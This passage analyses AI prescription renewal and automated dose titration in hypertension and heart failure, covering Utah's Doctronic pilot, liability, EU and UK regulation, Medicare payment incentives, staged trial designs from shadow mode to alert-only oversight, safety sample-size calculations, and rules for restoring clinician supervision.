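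Gerke, I. Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh criticised the pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026. As Technology Networks reports, they point out that patients also miss treatment because of cost, side effects, complicated regimens and poor understanding of their condition, none of which automated renewal alone can fix. Gerke accepts that automation may help some patients, but wants clinicians involved because people's health changes. She considers it dangerous to include drugs that need individualised doses, and several heart failure drugs on Utah's list need them.

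In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately and complained that the state had not consulted it. The board warned that patients who renew prescriptions without assessment may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were reviewing every renewal in the first phase and that the system had to prove safe before moving to the next. The pilot continued, and the state set up a working group with the board.

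The board's concern applies especially to heart failure. A patient taking a quarter of his target dose could renew it repeatedly without anyone considering an increase. Ordinary renewals can have the same problem, since doctors often approve them without speaking to the patient. A fair test would compare renewals by Doctronic and by ordinary practices, including how often each identifies patients who need a different dose.

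The pilot's legality under federal law is also unsettled. Gerke thinks that the pilot may violate the rule on licensed practitioners and that the software may be a device requiring FDA review. The Associated Press reports in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. That reduces the immediate risk for Doctronic, but it does not make the practice lawful, and the agency could change its position.

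### How a dose change differs from a renewal

| | Renewing 10 mg of lisinopril | Increasing it to 20 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the dose | A clinician | The software, unless a clinician set it in advance |
| Evidence that the patient tolerates it | She already takes it | None at the new dose |
| Information needed | Current prescription, symptoms, other drugs and any overdue tests | Also a reliable blood pressure average, recent test results and a check for missed tablets |
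| Follow-up | Usual monitoring | A blood test in two to four weeks and new home readings |
| Harm from a wrong approval | An existing problem continues or gets worse | The higher dose can cause a new problem |
| Harm from a wrong refusal | She may run out of tablets | Her blood pressure may stay too high |

Success with renewals would show that software can identify patients, reconcile prescriptions and recognise some reasons to call a physician, but not that it can choose a better dose or that anyone would respond to a later potassium result of 5.7 mmol/L.

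Utah kept the ban on dose changes when it announced three more clinical pilots in October 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). August AI can renew prescriptions for stable adults but cannot change their doses, while Nolla Health's software can start treatment with any of eight topical acne medicines.

According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 afterwards, then checks at least 10% each month. The state says it demands more evidence when a mistake could cause greater harm or be harder to undo. By that standard, raising an amlodipine dose would be a more likely next step than starting spironolactone.

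### Who answers for harm

Patients in Utah keep their right to sue if a renewal harms them. Each renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the company must either have malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. It cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability broadly.

Physicians' legal responsibility for AI renewals is less clear than the state suggests. Under the Doctronic contract, Utah's licensing division agrees not to enforce certain conduct rules against physicians merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched". *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) notes that the developer has similar protection if it keeps to its contract. Neither protection prevents a patient from suing.

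If the software missed that the 58-year-old was taking ibuprofen and the renewed lisinopril contributed to a kidney injury, she might sue Doctronic, the named physician or both. A court might have to decide whether a physician who never saw her case owed her a duty of care, and whether to treat the error as a product defect or as medical malpractice.

Automated dose changes would involve more parties. The developer might have written a faulty rule, the clinic might have assigned nobody to answer alerts, or a nurse might have ignored one. Contracts should state who is responsible for the rules, for staffing the alerts and for responding to them before the first patient joins. Otherwise the clinician whose name is on the prescription may be the easiest person to blame, as many of those surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues feared.

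### Rules in the EU and the UK

EU medical device law puts software that informs treatment decisions in at least class IIa, the lower of two medium-risk classes. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess software in any of these classes before it is sold. An agent that changes heart failure drugs would probably fall into class III, because a wrong spironolactone dose can be fatal.

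The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need such an assessment. People must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias and stop it. The Act does not require a clinician to approve every output, so it does not rule out alert-only oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

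Certification would not make the software a prescriber. EU law defines a prescription as one issued by a qualified professional, and member states decide which professions qualify. A new EU liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will still have to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent.

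Under the UK's Human Medicines Regulations 2012, a prescription-only medicine normally needs a prescription from an "appropriate practitioner", such as a doctor or a qualified nurse or pharmacist prescriber. Software does not qualify as an appropriate practitioner. As in the US, a clinician might be able to authorise a range of doses in advance, but software that chose the dose within that range would still have to meet the rules for medical devices.

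### How Medicare's ACCESS model pays

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 or older, has created a payment model that could make automation more attractive. ACCESS, a ten-year model with a planned start in July 2026, makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions and ties them to results, such as lower blood pressure. Empirical Health lists four groups of conditions:

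- hypertension, abnormal blood fats, prediabetes and obesity
- diabetes, chronic kidney disease and cardiovascular disease caused by narrowed arteries
- musculoskeletal pain
- depression and anxiety

Heart failure is not on the list, so the model mainly suits companies that treat hypertension.

Empirical Health puts the payments at $200 to $400 and argues that these rates force organisations to use AI because they cannot expand with staff alone. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but earlier programmes allow a rough check. If the payment is per patient per year and a nurse costs $60 an hour, it would cover between three and seven hours of nursing time. The Kenyan programme's estimate of 52 minutes over nine months is well below that. The Boston heart failure programme would exceed the time covered at the lower rate, since its navigators spent about four hours on the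 phone with each patient, excluding the pharmacists' work.

At Sentinel's $0.34 per reading, software for one reading a day would also cost $124 a year, or between a third and nearly two-thirds of the payment. The rates therefore encourage providers to limit staff time, but do not rule out employing clinicians. Night cover is an obvious place to save, because it may do little for average blood pressure.

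Payment by results could also reward a provider for doing nothing, because unusually high blood pressure readings tend to be lower when repeated (regression to the mean). Unless Medicare allows looser targets for frail patients, a provider would also have a financial reason to keep lowering the blood pressure of an 84-year-old who has already fallen twice.

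## Evidence that would justify less human involvement

Fixed payments give companies a reason to use fewer clinicians, but a developer would still have to show that patients stay safe. One way is to remove human checks in stages, with a study at each. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart rhythm drugs, proposes starting with stored records, then moving to silent testing, a randomised trial and finally monitoring in routine use. The trial compares AI-assisted prescribing with ordinary prescribing, so it would not show what happens when no clinician checks the decision, and alert-only oversight needs further stages.

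### Five stages

| Stage | Question | Result needed to move on | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records | Does the software follow its rules and avoid known dangerous choices? | No breach of a safety limit in about 3,000 varied cases, including rare ones | Whether patients would do better; facts missing from the record |
| Shadow mode | Does it still work on live data, when readings are late or missing? | Experts who don't know the source rate its decisions at least as highly as the clinicians'; staff could handle its alerts | How patients respond to its doses |
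| Prior approval | Do patients benefit, and what do clinicians correct? | Results at least as good as a pharmacist's or nurse's; few serious errors in an independent check | What happens when nobody checks first |
| Action with later review | Do clinicians find and reverse wrong changes in time? | Few reversals; no serious harm from a wrong change in about 3,000 patient-months | Whether the system would call for help if nobody reviewed its work |
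| Alert-only oversight | Do patients do as well without routine review? | Non-inferiority in a randomised trial; few missed escalations in a random audit | Very rare harms; safety after an update or in other patients |

These thresholds are suggestions, and no regulator requires them.

Ordinary records contain few patients with both high potassium and failing kidneys, so researchers have to add such cases deliberately. *TRIAGE*, a paper on assessing clinical AI, warns that even then, results on stored data can greatly overestimate how reliable a system will be in a clinic, where information is incomplete and people interrupt each other.

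In shadow mode, the system runs on live patient data, and researchers record its decisions without carrying them out. They can count missing readings, delays, alerts per day and patients outside the operating limits. But shadow mode tests single decisions, not a course of treatment. Suppose the software would raise the 58-year-old's lisinopril to 20 mg, but her doctor keeps her on 10 mg. Her readings next month will reflect the 10 mg dose, so researchers can't see what the software would have done after raising it.

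Researchers also need a rule for when to tell clinicians what the system has found. If it detects a potassium of 6.2 mmol/L that no clinician has seen, someone has to tell the patient's doctor, even though this changes the care under study.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for checks across patient groups and stress tests with extreme inputs before a system leaves shadow mode. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health services oversee AI after its release, cites research reporting that there is no formal guidance on shadow-mode studies. A company could therefore use the term for either a week or a year of testing. For blood pressure, the study should cover both winter and summer, because readings change with the season.

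ASSIST-HF, a pilot trial at an English hospital, compared an AI assistant with usual care for 12 weeks in 60 patients with newly diagnosed heart failure and a reduced ejection fraction. *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization* (Navarese, Leader and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff with no medical or nursing training asked patients in the AI group scripted questions every two weeks. The staff entered the answers and blood results, and GPT-4, a language model supplied with passages from heart failure guidelines, proposed drug changes. A cardiologist who was not in the room accepted, modified or rejected each proposal, so the trial belongs to the prior-approval stage. By the end, the AI group had better drug treatment, lower NT-proBNP and fewer hospital admissions.

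The paper calls this oversight "minimal", although the cardiologist reviewed every proposal. It reports no disagreements about safety between the cardiologist and the assistant. If the 30 patients in the AI group had six visits each, there were 180 proposals, and finding no disagreements in 180 is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 1.7%. The cardiologist also saw each proposal before forming an opinion, so automation bias could have hidden some disagreements.

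In a stronger check, a second clinician would choose treatment for a random sample of the same cases without seeing the proposals. Researchers could also plant faulty orders among the real ones, block them from reaching a pharmacy, and count how many the clinicians approve.

When clinicians review changes afterwards, the time between the patient's first new dose and the review matters as much as the number of reversals. A wrong amlodipine dose that a doctor reverses after four days will seldom have done much harm, but in a patient with poor kidney function, four days is long enough for spironolactone to cause dangerously high potassium. The system could therefore be allowed to change amlodipine doses with later review while spironolactone changes still need prior approval.

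Under alert-only oversight, the hardest errors to count are missed escalations, in which a patient needed a clinician but the system raised an alert too late or not at all. Researchers who examine only the alerts will not find the patients who had none, but staff could ring a random sample of those patients. If they call 300 and find nobody who needed a clinician, the true share among patients without an alert is probably below 1%.

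### Choosing the comparison

In ASSIST-HF, patients in the AI group had a visit every two weeks, while patients in usual care had visits based on clinical need and appointment availability. Navarese and colleagues list frequent visits first among the ways their approach could improve treatment. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the AI's recommendations from that of more frequent contact. The Medly trial in Toronto has the same problem.

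A harder test is to compare the software with a well-run service in which pharmacists or nurses follow a written protocol, as in the Boston programmes. If both groups of patients have the same drugs, targets, blood tests and number of contacts, any difference in outcomes should come mostly from who or what makes the dosing decisions. Software that only matches such a service could still be worthwhile if it costs less or reaches patients who have no pharmacist.

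Neither comparison isolates what a clinician's approval adds. To measure that, researchers have to give all patients the same system and randomise them to have dose changes either approved first or made directly. A three-group trial could test both the software and the approval step. Pharmacists or nurses would decide doses in the first group. The other two groups would use the same software, one with prior approval and the other with alert-only oversight.

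Comparing the first two groups would test the software's decisions, and comparing the last two would test the approval step. Requiring prior approval could even make outcomes worse, because patients wait longer for a needed dose increase when clinicians are slow to answer. Researchers should report that wait, since a hospital with faster reviewers might get a different result.

If clinicians accept every order without reading it, the last two groups will look alike and removing the clinicians will appear to make no difference. That result would hold for approval as those clinicians practised it, but careful review might still have prevented harm. The planted orders would help to show whether the groups looked alike because clinicians reviewed carelessly or because even careful review added nothing.

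In a registered trial, *Large Language Model-Generated Messages to Improve Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Heart Failure*, Mass General Brigham will randomise groups within its outpatient cardiology clinics to test a language-model tool that supports clinicians' treatment decisions. The trial may show whether the tool's messages improve prescribing, but not whether the clinicians reading them are necessary.

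### How many patients a safety study needs

Suppose that a system has acted alone for some time and caused no serious harm. The true rate of harm may still be above zero. If harms occur independently at a constant rate *r* per patient-month, the chance of seeing none in *T* patient-months is e^(−*rT*). The highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

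e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

To exclude a rate above 1 in 1,000 patient-months:

*T* ≈ 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 patient-months

This could mean 250 patients for a year or 1,000 patients for three months. The two are not equivalent, because high potassium and low blood pressure are most likely soon after a dose change. A year in which most doses stay the same adds many patient-months but little information about titration, so researchers should also report the number of dose changes.

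One serious harm per 1,000 patient-months is also not especially rare. A service with 10,000 patients would cause ten a month.

A system whose true event rate was half the limit, or 1 in 2,000 patient-months, would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 patient-months without an event. After one event, the study would need about 4,700 patient-months to exclude the same limit.

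The calculation works for harms that investigators can confidently trace to a dosing decision, but not for heart failure admissions, because many patients will be admitted whatever the system does. Assessing admissions requires a non-inferiority trial, which uses a comparison group to test whether a new approach is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin.

For a trial with equal groups, the number of patients in each is:

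*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the share of patients expected to have a serious event in both groups and *d* is the margin. For a one-sided 2.5% test, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of success if the two approaches are equally safe, *z*₂ is 1.28. If 5% of patients have a serious event and the margin is 1.5 percentage points:

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.015² ≈ 4,400 per arm

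The total of almost 8,900 is more than seven times the size of TASMINH4, before any allowance for drop-out. The choice of margin has a large effect:

| Margin, if 5% have a serious event | Patients per arm | Largest extra harm the trial would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | About 10,000 | 10 more patients per 1,000 |
| 1.5 percentage points | About 4,400 | 15 more patients per 1,000 |
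| 2 percentage points | About 2,500 | 20 more patients per 1,000 |
| 3 percentage points | About 1,100 | 30 more patients per 1,000 |

Patients and clinicians should help choose the non-inferiority margin before the trial, because no formula can determine which margin is acceptable. A wider margin needs a larger benefit to justify it, such as treating people who would otherwise get no titration.

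Trials in hypertension would need to be even larger because serious events are rarer. If 1% of patients had one and the margin were 0.3 percentage points, the same proportion of the event rate as before, the trial would need about 23,000 patients per arm. Requiring a trial that large for every unsupervised increase in amlodipine would probably prevent a useful service from starting. A smaller trial of blood pressure control and side effects, followed by close monitoring in routine use, seems a reasonable standard for that drug. Unsupervised increases in spironolactone need much stronger evidence.

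### What to measure

| Outcome | Hypertension | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment goal | Share of patients at their own target on a full set of home readings | Share on the target dose of each recommended class, with "highest tolerated dose" reported separately |
| Low blood pressure | Systolic below 100, or dizziness on standing | Systolic below 90, or dizziness or fainting at any pressure |
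| Falls | All falls, and falls that cause injury | The same |
| Kidney injury | A drop of more than 30% in estimated filtration that persists on a repeat test; any need for dialysis | The same, plus admissions for dehydration |
| High potassium | Above 5.5 mmol/L, with 6.0 or more counted separately | The same |
| Admissions | All unplanned stays, with stroke, heart attack and heart failure listed separately | All unplanned stays, heart failure stays, and days lost to hospital or death |
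| Deaths | All causes, and cardiovascular | The same |
| Missed escalations | For example, very high pressure with chest pain, or a fall that nobody followed up | For example, worsening breathlessness, or high potassium that nobody acted on |
| Clinician time | All minutes spent on reviews, calls, alerts and corrections | The same, plus night and weekend cover |

Both trial groups need blood tests on the same schedule, and staff should ask all patients about falls at fixed times. Otherwise, a system in daily contact with patients will pick up problems that go unrecorded under usual care. Hospital and insurance records can correct a similar bias in the reporting of admissions, as they did in TIM-HF2.

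Researchers should count patients who stop sending readings as not having reached the treatment goal, and still follow them for admissions and deaths. They should report technical staff time separately, since a system could save a nurse an hour but create an hour of work for an engineer.

### ADVOCATE's evaluation plan

The ADVOCATE programme covers many of these stages, but it sets an early deadline for FDA applications, which are due within 24 months, by about September 2028. ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to assess technical performance and clinical outcomes independently of the developers.

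Under the original call for proposals, which ARPA-H has since amended, two-month independent tests start in months 9 and 21. The first uses synthetic data and simulated patients. In the second, people consult the agents, and evaluators compare the agents' performance with cardiologists'. The evaluators also try difficult cases to find the agents' limits, and the results help ARPA-H decide which teams continue.

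The limit on the treating agent's serious errors tightens from 5% in the first year to 3% in the second. If the 3% applies to each dose decision, and errors are independent, the chance that a patient who needs ten decisions has at least one serious error is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

The supervisory agent should stop most of these errors. Still, an agent could show that its serious error rate is below 3% by handling about 100 cases without a serious error, far fewer than the 3,000 suggested for stored records. ARPA-H also wants the agents to be non-inferior to cardiologists in diagnosis, treatment, empathy and reasoning, but lists no non-inferiority margin.

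The randomised studies take place in a final 15-month phase. Health systems will compare the agents with usual care, measuring admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths, serious adverse events, costs and clinicians' time. If the timetable holds, the FDA applications will be due before this phase has produced any results.

Atman Health plans a shadow-mode study at one centre. At month 12 it intends to apply for an investigational device exemption, which allows a study to use an unauthorised device on patients. It aims to submit a De Novo application, the FDA's route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device, by month 24. That leaves less than a year to treat patients under the exemption. Reaching 3,000 patient-months in that time would require, for example, 500 patients for six months each. Tempus plans a prospective study at several centres but has not announced its size.

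The FDA could first authorise an agent within narrow operating limits and require further studies, much as it did with the first automated insulin device. Authorisation in 2028 would not by itself mean that the agent had matched clinician-approved care in a randomised trial.

Kaiser Permanente's study follows the early stages most closely. Kaiser will first test agents on stored records from northern California, then introduce those that suggest accurate treatment, with cardiologists overseeing them. According to ARPA-H's announcement, it will also run the agents in shadow mode. A pilot and a randomised trial will follow, with about 2,500 patients at up to 21 medical centres. Half the patients and their physicians will have the agent's help with treatment decisions, and the other half will have routine care with standard decision tools.

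The standard tools make this a somewhat harder comparison than one with usual care alone. But the physicians still appear to make the treatment decisions, so the trial would test assistance rather than alert-only oversight. The trial is also too small for a tight safety margin. With 1,250 patients per group and serious events in 5%, it would have 90% power only for margins of about 2.8 percentage points or wider.

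The consortium led by the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) includes five large health systems, rural clinics and two major electronic record systems. This variety should expose agents that work only with one hospital's data. The consortium can also compare results with the American Heart Association's patient registries. This can show whether an agent's patients reach unusually low doses, but it is weak evidence about safety because the registry patients may differ from the agent's in ways that nobody recorded.

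The plan is strongest on independent testing and the early stages. Its main gap is in the final phase, because none of the announced studies randomises patients to the same agent with and without a clinician approving its orders first. Health systems could add this comparison, since the software would need only a setting that sends one group's orders to a clinician. They would probably have to combine their results to reach 4,400 patients per arm.

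Another weakness is that ARPA-H wants the agents to accept remote updates during the final phase, based on feedback from patients and clinicians. If a developer changes the dosing rules halfway through, the result will reflect a mixture of two systems. It would be safer to freeze the rules and models for the trial, except for urgent safety fixes, and to report the date and content of each fix.

### When to restore closer supervision

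Evidence for alert-only oversight applies to one version of a system, in certain patients, with a certain team answering the alerts. A service should decide before it starts which changes would end that permission:

| Event | Immediate response | What would allow autonomy again |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained AI model | Keep the old version running, or return to prior approval | The new version passes the stored-record tests, shadow mode and a period of prior approval |
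| New dosing rule or guideline | Prior approval for the affected drugs | Tests confirm that the software applies the rule correctly |
| New population, such as patients with advanced kidney disease or another language | Prior approval for those patients | Enough patient-months and dose changes in that group |
| New cuff, laboratory link or record system | No dose changes based on its data | Its values match the old source |
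| Serious harm that the system caused or failed to flag | Prior approval for that drug or type of decision in every patient | Investigators find the cause, and the corrected version passes new tests |
| Too many missed escalations in an audit | Clinicians review every patient's recent data | A new audit meets the limit |

Even a seemingly small update can affect the system's decisions, because a new language model might record patients' answers differently and send different facts to an unchanged rules engine. Developers who rely on another company's model therefore need a contract that stops the supplier from replacing it without notice.

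Staff should investigate every serious harm, but they also need a rule for deciding when there have been too many to attribute to chance. If the accepted rate is 1 in 1,000 patient-months, a service would expect three in 3,000 patient-months. At that rate, seven or more would occur only about 3% of the time, so a count that high would be a good reason to return the whole service to prior approval.

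Health systems have little experience to guide them here. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership, feedback and ways to retire a model, but little direct evidence of how organisations do these things.

Returning to prior approval also requires staff the service may no longer employ. If 10,000 patients each have one dose change a month, clinicians would have to review about 330 orders a day, which is about 17 hours of work at three minutes per order. A service without that capacity would have to pause dose increases, and undertreated patients would wait until it hired enough staff or fixed the fault.
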